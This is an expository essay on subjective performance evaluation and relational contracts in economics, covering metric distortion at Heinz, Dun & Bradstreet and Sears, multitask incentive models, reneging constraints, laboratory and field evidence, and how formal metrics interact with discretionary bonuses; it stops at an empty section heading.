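# Subjective performance evaluation and relational contracts as complements to metrics

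## Work that can be judged but not proved

In subjective performance evaluation, a supervisor judges a person's work as a whole instead of using a count or a formula. Employers use it to set raises, bonuses and promotions, often alongside numbers. A court cannot check an opinion, so if an employer promises a bonus for good work and then calls the work poor, the worker has no legal remedy. The worker's only protection, if there is any, is an informal understanding that economists call a relational contract. Economists first studied subjective evaluation in factories, offices and banks, but it also applies to AI systems, since anyone who delegates work to one must choose between a fixed test and an overall judgment.

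*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) begins its case for judgment with three American companies whose pay formulas went wrong. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. They delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments to customers and paying for services before the company received them. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, paid its salespeople no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 it faced millions of dollars in lawsuits over allegations that sales staff had overstated customers' past usage to sell them more. Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops out of the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, California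 officials prepared to close the business across the state, and Sears abolished the plan in 1992.

Each company got more of what it paid for. Heinz lost flexibility by tying up money in prepayments, and the damage to the reputations of Dun & Bradstreet and Sears was plausibly much larger than the short-run gain. Baker and colleagues draw the narrow lesson that the companies chose the wrong measures, and that paying for performance could have worked with better ones. For most jobs, however, nobody has a better measure that would hold up in court.

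### Metrics, judgments and promises

A *metric* is a measure of performance that an outsider can check and a formula can use, such as units sold or a division's earnings. The *principal* is the party who wants the work, such as an employer or client. *Distortion* is the mismatch between what raises a metric and what the principal values. For example, a Sears mechanic could earn more from a needless brake job, just as from a necessary one, even though the needless job harmed Sears.

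Performance is *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if they could also prove it to a court or other third party. Much work is observable but not verifiable. A shop manager who has spent a year beside a mechanic knows whether the mechanic is honest with customers, and so does the mechanic, but neither could prove it at a reasonable cost. An expert witness might settle the question for one car, but no employer could afford to call one for every car.

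A *formal contract* is an agreement that a third party can enforce, so it must rest on verifiable facts. A *subjective evaluation* is an evaluator's judgment of performance that no third party can verify. The principal can still promise a bonus for a good evaluation, but that promise is part of a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that each side keeps because the continuing relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking the agreement. (Baker and colleagues call the two kinds of contract "explicit" and "implicit".) The relationship's value today depends on the *discount rate*, the rate at which a party marks down future money. At 10 per cent a year, $110 next year is worth $100 now. A firm with a high discount rate places little value on next year's cooperation, so it has more reason to withhold this year's bonus.

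The difference between metrics and subjective evaluations is whether a court can verify the result, not whether there is a number. A customer-satisfaction score consists entirely of opinions, and nobody could prove that a guest who ticked "dissatisfied" was right. But if a contract pays a hotel manager $5,000 for an average above 4.5, a court only has to check the average. The score is therefore a metric, and it has a metric's faults, since the manager can try to raise it by handing out vouchers just before the survey.

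A diving judge's mark of 8.5 is a trained opinion that no court will reassess, but the fact that the judge awarded it is public. A sponsor can therefore write a formal contract that pays the diver for a certain mark, using the mark as a metric. If the sponsor did the marking instead, a court could still enforce payment based on the recorded mark, but the sponsor could avoid paying by marking low, and the diver could not prove that the mark was too low.

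Like the sponsor's mark, a supervisor's yearly rating on a five-point scale is given by someone who acts for the party who pays, even though it looks like a metric. Terstiege (2013), in *Objective versus Subjective Performance Evaluations*, describes a former pay system at the US Department of Defense. According to many complaints to a review panel, supervisors were pressured not to give too many ratings of 4 out of 5, apparently for lack of money.

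A firm and a worker can also agree in advance how to measure performance, but let the boss decide later how much the measure will count. The payment can't be verified even though every input can, because nobody can prove which weight the boss should have chosen. The arrangement therefore depends on trust as much as a plain *discretionary bonus* does, which is a reward that the principal has promised for good work but could refuse to pay without legal penalty. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in leaving such a contract vague, because a boss who can tell that the metric overstated someone's contribution this year can scale the reward down.

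### Where the effort goes

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing, and thought a flat wage would be better. The usual economic model left out this risk because it gave the worker a single task, so pay could change only how hard he worked at it. When he has several tasks, pay also affects how he divides his attention among them.

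Their sharpest result concerns a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. In the model, the job is worth nothing to her without some of these. Each hour takes the builder the same effort whatever he spends it on, and he will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

Suppose the builder willingly works eight hours for a flat fee. He does not mind how he divides them, so he follows the owner's wishes, perhaps spending four hours on speed and four on care. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing early, however small, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra, so he spends all eight on speed. The job is finished on time but without the care the owner wanted. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the builder does not mind risk.

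This extreme conclusion depends on extreme assumptions. Few jobs become worthless when one part of them suffers, and few workers drop everything else for a trivial bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze milder cases. When tasks compete for the worker's effort but are not perfect substitutes, the best bonus on the measured task is smaller but need not be zero. When one task makes another easier, as when students who have mastered basic skills are easier to teach to reason, the bonus should be larger than it would otherwise be. A metric that misses part of the job can therefore still be worth paying on, depending on how the unmeasured work competes with the measured work.

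Some business practices fit the argument. A fast-food franchisee pays at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keeps the rest, while the manager of a very similar restaurant owned by the chain typically has no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom reason that a strong bonus would lead the hired manager to neglect the long-run value of a restaurant the chain owns. They also cite research on electronics companies, in which the difficulty of measuring an individual salesperson's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. Neither comparison is an experiment, and people who buy franchises may differ from people who take a salary.

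### Why the best bonus shrinks

Many metrics pick up something of everything, only in the wrong proportions. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts on such metrics generally fall short of the ideal even when the worker is indifferent to risk. A compact version of the model appears in Baker and colleagues. Each day the worker privately learns how strongly effort will move the metric compared with how strongly it will move the firm's true value. Call that ratio μ. When μ is about 1, effort raises both. When it is near 0, effort helps the firm and leaves the metric where it was, and when it is far above 1, a little effort lifts the metric and does the firm hardly any good. On average μ equals 1, so the metric has no overall bias. The best bonus, as a fraction of what the contribution is worth to the firm, is

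1 / (1 + variance of μ).

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a worker who faces different kinds of day is mathematically the same as a worker with different tasks, so a two-task example will show where the formula comes from. Suppose a salesperson wins new customers and looks after existing ones. Each unit of effort on either task is worth $100 to the firm. Effort of *e* units on a task costs her the equivalent of $50 × *e*², so each additional unit is harder than the last. The firm sets her salary just high enough to make the job worth taking, so it covers the cost of her effort. It therefore wants to maximize the value of her effort minus that cost.

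| Metric points per unit of effort (new customers, old customers) | Variance | Best bonus per point | Resulting effort (new, old) | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | $100 | 1 and 1 | $100 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | $80 | 1.2 and 0.4 | $80 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | $50 | 1 and 0 | $50 |

Suppose the firm uses the metric in the bottom row and keeps the bonus at $100 a point. Each unit of effort on new customers then earns her $200, so she puts in two units. These produce $200 of value at a cost of $200, for a net gain of zero. Halving the bonus raises the net gain to $50, the most the firm can achieve with this metric, but she still gives the old customers no attention. The two tasks do not compete for her time in this example. If they did, a bonus on new customers would also reduce any attention she gave the old ones without being paid for it.

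Weak incentives are a sensible response to a distorted metric, but Heinz, Dun & Bradstreet and Sears used strong ones. The other response is to add information, usually the opinion of someone who has watched the work. Opinion and metrics can help or hinder each other, because a good metric can also reduce what a firm loses by breaking its promises.

### Luck and ambition

A noisy metric moves for reasons outside the worker's control, which is a different fault from distortion. Some companies pay ordinary employees based on the whole firm's profit, and Chicago Booth's *Forget about CEOs, how Should We Pay Employees?* quotes the economist Michael Gibbs as saying that this amounts to using a lottery ticket as the performance measure. One clerk's effort barely affects profit, so the main problem is noise. Distortion matters less because profit is close to what the owners want. Andrabi and Brown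 (2022) make the same distinction in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, a study of teachers' pay in Pakistan. Noise concerns how closely pay follows what the employee does, and distortion concerns how well the rewards for different actions match what those actions are worth to the organisation.

A subjective evaluation may or may not be noisy or distorted. It is subjective because no outsider can verify it. A farmhand's pay may depend on a harvest determined mostly by rain, but a court can still verify the harvest's weight. Averaging over several years will reduce the noise in the harvest, but it will not make a needless repair useful or let an outsider verify a supervisor's opinion.

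People also work hard for employers who have promised them nothing. A junior analyst may stay late because a strong record will bring offers from other firms, a motive economists call *career concerns*. The next employer may judge her record as subjectively as her current boss does, but it pays in order to hire someone who seems able, and has no promise to break. A firm that owes a discretionary bonus has already received the work, so paying only costs it money unless it cares about the later consequences.

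### How common it is

Andrabi and Brown, drawing on earlier research, report that managers determine at least one part of compensation for 85 per cent of full-time employees in the United States. This measure is broad, since a single discretionary raise is enough to count. Eurofound's *Variable attitudes towards variable pay in Europe* reports that close to half of companies in Europe link some pay to management's appraisal of individual performance, while about a third link some to individual results.

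Figures on bonuses come mostly from large American firms. Kevin J. Murphy and Paul Oyer examined 280 of them in a 2003 study. By Terstiege's account, 43 per cent showed discretion over the size of the bonus pool and 67 per cent over how to divide it. Terstiege also cites an earlier study, which found that boards had at least some discretion over bonuses in 190 of 248 firms. In *Do CEOs Deserve Their Raises?*, Groen-Xu, Huang and Lu collected 649 publicly available employment agreements for chief executives of S&P 500 companies between 1994 and 2008. They found that 55 per cent scheduled a subjective performance review, and that the reward was almost always a rise in base salary.

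More recent evidence suggests that executive bonuses rely more on formulas. Boyd, in *Branching Out*, reports that annual plans with set measures have replaced the year-end discretionary bonus. Wu (2024), in *Discretion in the Post-Pandemic Era*, looked at 289 companies worth more than $15 billion each and found that only 35, or 12 per cent, had used discretion to adjust the formula's result in the previous year. Of the 34 that disclosed the amount, 25 cut the payout. The insurer Hartford Financial, for example, lowered its result from 164 to 148 per cent of target because unplanned property sales had swollen the returns. Wu's 12 per cent is not directly comparable with Murphy and Oyer's 67 per cent, because Wu counted boards that overrode a formula in a single year, whereas Murphy and Oyer counted firms with room for judgment in paying bonuses.

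Terstiege cites two studies that found subjective evaluation more often in jobs with many tasks, roughly as the multitask argument predicts. Even employers with excellent metrics use it. Baker and colleagues report that Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker famous for its piece rates, has typically paid half of a worker's yearly earnings as a bonus that depends on management's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

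Traders at investment banks fit less neatly, because a bank can measure a trader's profit every day. Yet a study of 17 American banks found that traders' bonuses depended largely on subjective appraisal. Baker and colleagues treat the banks as another case of using judgment to correct a metric. Terstiege suspects that firms also want to keep their assessments secret. If a worker learns early that a project is going badly, the firm may have to raise the later bonus to keep him trying, and a worker who foresees this has a reason to fail on purpose at the start. Keeping the assessment secret until the job is over removes that incentive. If this is right, some firms would choose judgment even when a good metric is available.

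## Why a promise no court enforces can be believed

In a firm's last year of business, a selfish owner would refuse to pay any discretionary bonus. The worker would expect this and make no effort, so the firm would not pay a salary, and a job that could have benefited them both would not exist.

A firm that expects to stay in business has a reason to keep its promises, because a worker it has cheated will not work for a promise again. Clive Bull analyzed this idea in a 1987 article, *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts*. Baker and colleagues use a similar model without a metric as a benchmark before they add one. Some earlier models also relied on the value of a continuing job, but in those the threat of dismissal kept the worker from shirking. In Bull's kind of model, the firm is the one tempted to cheat, and it never dismisses anyone for poor work.

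### How large a bonus a firm can promise

Each year the worker either succeeds or fails at something the firm cares about, and both can see which. A success is worth 1 to the firm and a failure 0. The worker's effort, *a*, is the probability that he succeeds. Effort lowers his payoff by γ*a*², where γ (gamma) measures how hard he finds it. The firm pays a salary and promises a bonus of *b* for a success.

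Suppose he trusts the promise. His expected bonus is *ab*, so he chooses the effort that makes *ab* − γ*a*² as large as possible. A little more effort earns him *b* per unit and costs him 2γ*a* per unit, and these balance when

*a* = *b* / (2γ).

Twice the bonus therefore brings twice the effort. Putting this value of *a* into γ*a*² gives the cost of his effort, *b*²/(4γ).

The firm sets the salary just high enough for him to take the job. His salary and expected bonus together must cover the cost of his effort plus *w*, the amount he could get elsewhere. The firm's average pay bill is therefore *b*²/(4γ) + *w*, and the average value of his work is *a*. Its expected yearly profit is the difference:

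*V*(*b*) = *b*/(2γ) − *b*²/(4γ) − *w*.

Profit is highest when *b* equals 1, the full value of a success, because the worker then weighs the full benefit of his effort against its cost.

Now suppose that he has succeeded and the bonus is due. If the firm keeps the money, it gains *b* today, but he never trusts it again and it earns nothing from the job in later years. If it pays, it can expect a profit of *V*(*b*) every year from next year on. With a discount rate of *r*, that stream is worth *V*(*b*)/*r* today. (At 5 per cent, for example, $1 a year forever is worth $20.) The firm pays if *V*(*b*)/*r* is at least as large as *b*, or equivalently if

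*V*(*b*) ≥ *rb*.

The *reneging constraint* is that the future value of keeping a promise must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it today. A worker who knows the firm's position can compare the two himself, and he should believe a promised bonus only if it satisfies the constraint.

Baker and colleagues use an example with γ = 3 and *w* = 0.02. If a success is a contract worth $1 million, this *w* means the worker could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere. With the ideal bonus of $1 million, he succeeds about one year in six, and the firm's expected profit is about $63,000 a year.

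| Discount rate | Value today of future profit with a $1 million bonus | Largest bonus the worker can believe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.27 million | $1 million |
| 7% | $905,000 | about $890,000 |
| 10% | $633,000 | none |

At 7 per cent the firm would rather keep $1 million than protect future profits worth $905,000, so it has to promise a smaller bonus. Any bonus between about $270,000 and $890,000 would be believable, and the firm chooses the largest because it is closest to the ideal. A bonus below that range would not be believable either, because it brings so little effort that the firm has hardly any profit left to protect after matching the worker's outside pay.

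The bonus the firm can credibly promise also drops suddenly to zero as the discount rate rises. At a rate just under 8.5 per cent the firm can credibly offer about $490,000, and just above that rate it can offer nothing. Higher outside pay for the worker has a similar effect, because it reduces the profit the firm would lose by breaking its promise. If he could get $30,000 elsewhere instead of $20,000, no bonus would be believable at a discount rate of 7 per cent.

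The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real firm. With the $1 million bonus, the lowest salary the worker would accept is about minus $63,000. He would be paying for the chance to earn the bonus, which few employers could arrange.

### Who has to gain from continuing

In this example the firm takes all the gains from the job, and the worker does no better than he would elsewhere. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson showed in 1989 that the gains could instead go to the worker, or to both. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson 2010) derives the result from what each side needs.

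Suppose a year's good work costs the worker $3,000 in effort, and the firm can always tell whether he has done it. He will do it if the bonus plus what he would lose by losing the job is at least $3,000. The firm will pay the bonus if losing him would cost it at least as much as the bonus. Suppose these two losses have a combined present value of $3,500.

If the firm gets the whole $3,500 gain from continuing, a bonus of $3,000 satisfies both sides. If the worker gets all of it, the firm cannot credibly promise any bonus, but it doesn't need to, because he will not risk losing such a good job. If the firm gets $2,000 and the worker $1,500, any bonus from $1,500 to $2,000 will work. The bonus only moves money from one side to the other, so it cancels out when the two conditions are added, and the *joint* gain from continuing must be at least the $3,000 cost of the effort. A joint gain of $2,500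 would be too small, however it was shared.

Poor monitoring raises the joint gain needed to make the promise believable. If the firm checks the work only half the time, a worker who shirks has an even chance of not being caught. Malcomson's formula divides the cost of effort by the probability of a check, so the required joint gain rises to $6,000.

Jonathan Levin's 2003 article, also called *Relational Incentive Contracts*, extended the argument to jobs where effort only changes the odds of a good result. In these jobs, the gap between the worker's best and worst possible reward in a year can be no larger than the present value of the joint gain. In the $1 million example, the gap is the bonus and the firm has all the gain, so Levin's limit is the same as the reneging constraint. Replacing half the bonus for success with a fine for failure would not avoid this limit. The firm would have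 less reason to cheat, but the worker would be tempted to quit rather than pay the fine, so he would need a gain of his own from staying.

Levin also showed that if circumstances are the same every year, both sides see the results, and neither minds risk, the firm and the worker can do no better than to use the same salary and bonus terms every year. Instead of rewarding the worker with better terms later, the firm can pay an equivalent reward in cash now. This argument requires that the firm can pay discretionary bonuses. In a 2002 model by Debraj Ray that rules them out, all the reward has to come from later terms, and the best arrangements eventually shift in the worker's favor. Evaluations that the worker cannot see also need a different kind of contract.

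All of these results require the relationship to be worth more than what the parties could find elsewhere. MacLeod (2000), in *Complexity and Contract*, points out that a relational contract cannot produce any effort in a perfectly competitive market, where each side can replace the other at once and lose nothing. Malcomson suggests that the extra value could come from equipment or skills that suit only this relationship, what the two have learned about each other, or other people's wariness of anyone whose last relationship ended for no good reason.

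A firm can also gain from keeping its promises because doing so protects its reputation. Bull observed that if a firm's conduct is public, it loses the trust of other workers when it cheats one. In Baker and colleagues' model, the promise can be believed even if the firm hires a new worker every year, provided that each one learns how it treated the earlier ones. A firm has less to lose from breaking its promise if its former workers can't tell others about it.

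### Last years and second chances

The model assumes that both sides follow a *trigger strategy*: they cooperate until one of them cheats and then never cooperate again. One objection is that no job lasts forever. If everyone knows that the firm will close in year 15, it will not pay a bonus that year, so the worker will not work. Neither side then has any future cooperation to lose by cheating in year 14. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never cooperate at all.

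The promise unravels only if the job has a known last year, and most jobs do not. Baker and colleagues show that a job that might end after any year works like a permanent job with a higher discount rate. If the true rate is *s* and the yearly chance of ending is *q*, the effective rate is (*s* + *q*)/(1 − *q*). A firm with a true rate of 3 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of closing has an effective rate of 5.1 per cent, and in the $1 million example it can still credibly promise the ideal bonus. If the chance of closing rises to 7 per cent, the effective rate is nearly 11 per cent and the firm cannot credibly promise any bonus.

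David Kreps and colleagues gave a different reply in 1982, which applies even when the last year is known. Suppose a few people keep their promises out of fairness, and nobody can tell who they are. A selfish person then gains by keeping his promises too until near the end, because he would lose the benefits of being trusted if he were found out. A few fair people can therefore lead many selfish people to keep their promises for most of that time.

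The other objection is that the firm and the worker could renegotiate after a breach. The worker is supposed to refuse all further promises, but he then gives up whatever he could gain from a fresh start. The job is the same as it was on the first day, so if the two could agree then, they could agree again now. A firm that expects to be forgiven has no reason to pay. Baker and colleagues leave the problem aside, on the grounds that theorists had not settled it and that the theorists' abstract games omit the institutions that affect renegotiation in real labour markets.

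Levin's article gives a better answer, which is that the injured party can continue a profitable relationship on terms that leave the cheat no better off than if it had ended. A cheated worker could, for example, demand a higher salary in advance. The joint gain stays as large as before, so any renegotiation that helped the cheat would hurt the injured party. This meets the logical objection, but it assumes that a worker who has just been cheated will calmly work out the right new salary.

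### Knowing what was promised

So far the worker has known exactly what a success is and what the firm owes for it. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) distinguish the problem of *credibility*, persuading others that one will keep a promise, from the problem of *clarity*, getting them to understand what the promise is. They think clarity is at least as serious a problem, and a firm that is willing to pay can still fail to make its promise understood.

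Their best example is the Swiss bank Credit Suisse, which bought the American investment bank First Boston and renamed it CS First Boston. In the first two years the whole industry did badly. Credit Suisse paid bonuses that were low by past standards but similar to those at rival banks, and the bankers stayed. In the third year CS First Boston did better than before but worse than its rivals, and Credit Suisse paid higher bonuses than before but lower ones than those rivals paid.

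The bankers believed that the owners had broken a promise to match market pay, which they said was the rule in their industry. Credit Suisse, the owner, answered that the rule was to pay for performance. Nobody could have discovered the disagreement for two years, because both rules had led to the same pay. Credit Suisse kept to its policy, and many prominent bankers left. Gibbons and Henderson allow for a less innocent explanation, in which the owners understood the bankers' rule but decided that a top investment bank had become too expensive. A banker with a disappointing bonus would have had trouble telling which explanation was true.

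Even long experience may leave such gaps. Lincoln Electric had paid bonuses in Cleveland for decades before its overseas losses raised the question of whether a fair bonus for Cleveland workers should depend on Cleveland's profit or the whole company's.

At Toyota, workers and supervisors both have discretion. A worker who sees a problem on the assembly line can pull the andon cord to alert a supervisor, and if the supervisor cannot solve the problem, the line may stop. The worker has to know which problems justify pulling the cord. He also has to know what the supervisor could do in return, such as punish him for an honest mistake or use his ideas for improvement to cut jobs. The supervisor has to distinguish a worker who is being careful from one who wants a rest.

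Gibbons and Henderson distinguish *task knowledge*, which is knowing what to do oneself, from *relational knowledge*, which is knowing what the other side could do, how each side could cheat or retaliate, and what everyone would gain or lose. They argue that relational knowledge is probably harder to acquire, partly because when things go well nobody sees any cheating or punishment to learn from.

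Gibbons and Henderson find the same difficulty at the drug company Merck, which asked its researchers to behave almost like academic scientists. Merck wanted them to publish and attend conferences so that they would keep up with discoveries about the causes of disease, but it also wanted drugs. No formula could specify how many papers were enough or which conferences were worth attending. If a scientist published well and her budget did not grow, her manager might be breaking the understanding, or might be responding properly to a laboratory that had produced no plausible drugs. Gibbons and Henderson suggest that this is one reason rivals were slow to copy Merck even when they agreed that its method worked.

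Two laboratory studies removed the conflict of interest between partners. In each, one player saw something and had to tell a partner about it using messages that had no agreed meaning at the start, and both earned money when the partner understood. Pairs in the same situation developed different private languages, and some took longer than others. If people who want the same thing need time to understand each other, a boss and a worker who disagree about money will probably need more.

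### Agreement and error

Writing down more of the terms would help only up to a point. MacLeod imagines a job with several tasks, each of which has, on any day, one of two values to the firm and one of two costs to the worker. With ten tasks there are more than a million combinations. If agreeing on the right response to each combination costs one cent, the contract costs about $10,000. With 15 tasks it costs about $10 million. Judging the work afterwards is far cheaper, because the parties need to consider only what happened.

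MacLeod argues that disagreement over a worker's performance does more damage than error in judging it. In his model, the firm and the worker each form an opinion of whether the work was acceptable. Suppose good work looks bad to both of them one time in five. The firm can correct for this by raising a $1,000 bonus to $1,250. Good work then earns $1,000 on average, so a worker who does not mind risk has the same reason to try.

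Now suppose that the firm still rejects good work one time in five, but the worker thinks the work was good. He can't tell whether the firm is cheating him. If he let it pass, the firm could save money by always claiming that the work was bad, so the firm has to lose something when they disagree. The worker can't be the one who receives it, or he could gain by always claiming that his work was good. In a continuing relationship, the firm's loss can be that he leaves. Honest differences of opinion will then sometimes end a good relationship, and this will happen more often the less the two judgments agree.

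MacLeod concludes that the contract's efficiency depends on how closely the firm's and the worker's judgments are correlated, not on human error as such. In principle, the two can do as well as perfect judges if they make the same mistakes. Judging by his formulas, however, the larger bonus needed to make up for shared mistakes also gives the firm more reason to break its promise, so the relationship must be worth more for the promise to hold. The model also assumes that both sides always recognise failure.

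### Evidence from an artificial labour market

The reneging constraint predicts less cooperation when people gain more by cheating or future dealings matter less to them. Gibbons and Henderson collect tests of this in settings other than employment. In an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, people played a game in which each could gain by cheating the other. They cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. A study of 161 countries from 1960 to 2006 found 98 seizures of foreign-owned oil assets, which were more likely when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Suppliers in Vietnam gave their customers more time to pay when fewer rival suppliers were within a kilometre.

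*Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on employment. Students in Zurich played seven firms and ten workers for 15 periods. In each period, a firm could offer a wage from 1 to 100 and ask for a level of effort, either publicly to all workers or privately to one. Each firm could hire only one worker, so at least three workers were always without a job, and they received 5 points. A firm that hired someone earned ten times the worker's effort, minus the wage. The worker earned the wage minus the cost of the effort, which rose more and more steeply as effort increased.

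The experimenters enforced the wage in every version of the game. In one version, workers had to supply the effort they had agreed to. In two others, they could choose any level of effort. One of these kept everyone's identification number the same, so a firm could return to a worker who had served it well. The other changed the numbers at random each period, so nobody could build a relationship. Comparing these two versions shows what relationships add to ordinary fairness.

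When the students could recognise each other, most trades began with a private offer, and firms stopped hiring workers who had supplied little effort. In successful relationships, firms shared their gains generously and workers worked hard. Malcomson describes the increase in effort over one-off dealings as huge, though effort still fell short of the level that enforcement produced. If all the students had been selfish and known that the others were too, workers would have supplied the minimum effort whenever they were free to choose it, because everyone knew which period was the last.

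In the last period, effort stayed above the minimum and was higher when the firm had been more generous before. No future reward can explain this, so some of the students must have cared about returning a favour. But fairness alone does not explain the results, because effort was much higher under repeated dealing than between strangers. The combination fits Kreps and colleagues' answer to the problem of a known last period.

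Because the wage was binding, the experiment tested whether *workers* would keep a promise. They did so to hold on to a good job when others had none. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) reversed the numbers, so that ten firms competed for seven workers. Long relationships still formed, but less often, because workers were more likely to turn down an offer to stay and leave for another firm. Average effort was almost the same as in the first experiment. Firms had to pay more, and workers responded to higher wages with more effort even outside lasting relationships.

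Brown and colleagues also cite an experiment by Steven Wu and Brian Roe in which relationships led *firms* to pay the wages they had promised, which is closer to the problem of a discretionary bonus. All of these games had simple rules and lasted a few hours at most. Effort was a number that both sides could see, so clarity was not a problem.

### Kenyan roses

*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) studies Kenyan growers who export roses to foreign buyers under informal agreements that the buyers can hardly enforce in court. Growers can also sell on a spot market, where anyone may buy at the day's price. When the spot price rises above the agreed price, a grower can earn more by breaking the agreement.

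This temptation can be used to measure trust. Suppose a grower delivers 10,000 roses at 20 cents each on a day when the spot price is 30 cents. He gives up $1,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to him. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2010) explain in an earlier version of the study that this method puts a lower bound on the value of each relationship without asking anyone how much they trust their partner. They found that this value limited how much the two sides traded, as the reneging constraint would predict, and that older relationships were more valuable.

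The violence that followed Kenya's election in December 2007 cut the growers' supply without warning, and they had to decide which buyers to disappoint. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that deliveries were highest to buyers in relationships of middling age, and lower to both the newest and the oldest. Growers who cared only about protecting their most valuable relationships should have put the oldest buyers first.

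They explain the pattern by reputation, meaning what the buyer believes about the grower's reliability. A grower has little to protect with a new buyer, but after a few years the relationship is valuable and he still has something to prove. An old customer already knows that he is reliable and will not change her mind because of one bad month, particularly one with an obvious cause. A simple trigger strategy doesn't allow for this patience, because under it the buyer stops trading after any missed delivery. The evidence supports the idea that the prospect of future trade leads people to keep their promises, but it also suggests that partners learn about each other in ways that the basic model leaves out.

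### IBM

For many years IBM had an informal policy of lifetime employment. By the early 1990s its profits had been falling for several years, and its managers no longer expected much from the mainframe computers it had relied on. The company began to offer early retirement. According to press accounts that Baker and colleagues collected, it encouraged supervisors to suggest the offer to particular managers, some of whom suspected that a worse one would follow if they refused. IBM reportedly also moved unproductive staff into jobs where it could document their poor performance and dismiss them for cause, which avoided formal layoffs.

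Baker and colleagues interpret these events using the reneging constraint. When expected profits fall, the firm has less to lose by breaking its word. Workers can see this too, so they may stop believing a promise before the firm openly breaks it. That would explain why IBM's efforts to appear faithful to the old policy met so much scepticism. The company later abandoned the policy, split into more independent units and judged each one on figures such as revenue and profit, relying less on promises backed by IBM's reputation as a whole.

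The case fits the theory but cannot test it the way the roses or the experiment can. A company with a shrinking business has an ordinary reason to employ fewer people, whatever it has promised them, and new managers might have preferred numerical targets anyway. The case does show that a promise can depend on conditions nobody mentioned when making it. Here, the promise of a job for life depended on the future of the mainframe, which the employees who relied on it may not have known.

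## When metrics support judgment and when they undermine it

IBM turned to numbers after its promises had stopped working. Metrics can also directly weaken or strengthen a firm's promise to pay a discretionary bonus. A firm that breaks this promise can stay in business by paying only for what a court can verify, and the better its metric, the less it loses by doing without the discretionary bonus. But a metric also makes the job more profitable while the firm keeps its promise, so the firm has more to lose by breaking it. Baker and colleagues modeled a job with both kinds of bonus to find out which effect is stronger.

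### Two bonuses in one job

The worker now has two ways to add to his salary. The firm promises a discretionary bonus of *b* if it judges the year's work a success, and a formal contract obliges it to pay *m* if the metric reaches its target. As before, μ is how strongly effort moves the metric compared with how strongly it moves the firm's true value, and the worker learns it before he chooses his effort:

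*a* = (*b* + μ*m*) / (2γ).

The metric's distortion, *v*, is the variance of μ. A metric that counts only one of *n* equally valuable tasks has a distortion of *n* − 1, so a distortion of 1 is like counting one task in two, and a distortion of 3 is like counting one in four.

For any discretionary bonus, the best metric bonus is

*m* = (1 − *b*) / (1 + *v*).

The discretionary bonus supplies a share *b* of the ideal incentive. The metric works on what is left, and the firm scales it down for distortion just as it would if it used the metric alone. If the firm could credibly promise the full value of a success, it would not use the metric at all. With this choice of *m*, yearly profit is

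*V* = [1 − (1 − *b*)² × *v*/(1 + *v*)] / (4γ) − *w*.

Suppose the firm refuses to pay a discretionary bonus that it owes. The worker will never trust another promise, but Baker and colleagues assume that he will still accept a formal contract, because a court can enforce it. The firm therefore loses only the difference between its profit with both bonuses and its profit from using the metric alone or closing, whichever is better.

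Using the metric alone, the firm earns a profit of 1/[4γ(1 + *v*)] − *w* a year. In the earlier example, where a success is worth $1 million, γ is 3 and the worker could earn $20,000 elsewhere, the profit is positive only if the distortion is below 19/6, or about 3.2. The firm would barely make a profit with a metric that counts one task in four, and would lose money with one that counts one in five.

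### A metric good enough to fall back on

When the metric alone is profitable, the yearly gain from keeping the promise is

*b*(2 − *b*)/(4γ) × *v*/(1 + *v*).

The reneging constraint requires this to be at least *rb*. Dividing both sides by *b* and rearranging gives the largest bonus the worker can believe, up to the ideal of 1:

*b* = 2 − 4γ*r*(1 + *v*)/*v*.

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, this is positive only if *v* is greater than 12/13. The table shows the best arrangement at that discount rate for metrics of different quality.

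| Distortion | Metric bonus | Discretionary bonus | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | none | $63,000 |
| 0.5 | $667,000 | none | $36,000 |
| 12/13 | $520,000 | none | $23,000 |
| 2 | $147,000 | $560,000 | $53,000 |
| 19/6 | $63,000 | $737,000 | $59,000 |
| 5 | $46,000 | $727,000 | $58,000 |
| No metric available | – | $694,000 | $56,000 |

Profit can rise as the metric gets worse. A firm with a distortion of 12/13 earns $23,000, less than half of what it would earn if the metric did not exist. At other distortions between about 0.1 and 2.4, the metric's existence also lowers profit, but by less. The firm would like to promise never to fall back on the metric, but no court would enforce that promise either, and after a breach the firm would have every reason to use the metric.

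Patience does not always make a discretionary bonus credible. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a firm with no metric can credibly promise the full $1 million and get ideal effort. If the firm has a metric with a distortion below 3/7, it cannot credibly promise any discretionary bonus, even though the metric alone produces less profit. In the 1994 published version, Baker and colleagues stress that a sufficiently effective formal contract can rule out even informal agreements that would have worked perfectly.

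Outside pay drops out of the constraint here as long as the metric alone remains profitable, though it mattered a great deal when the firm had only its promise. If other employers offer the worker another $10,000, the firm has to match it whether it keeps its word or breaks it, so the raise lowers the firm's profit without changing its incentive to keep its word.

### A metric that cannot stand alone

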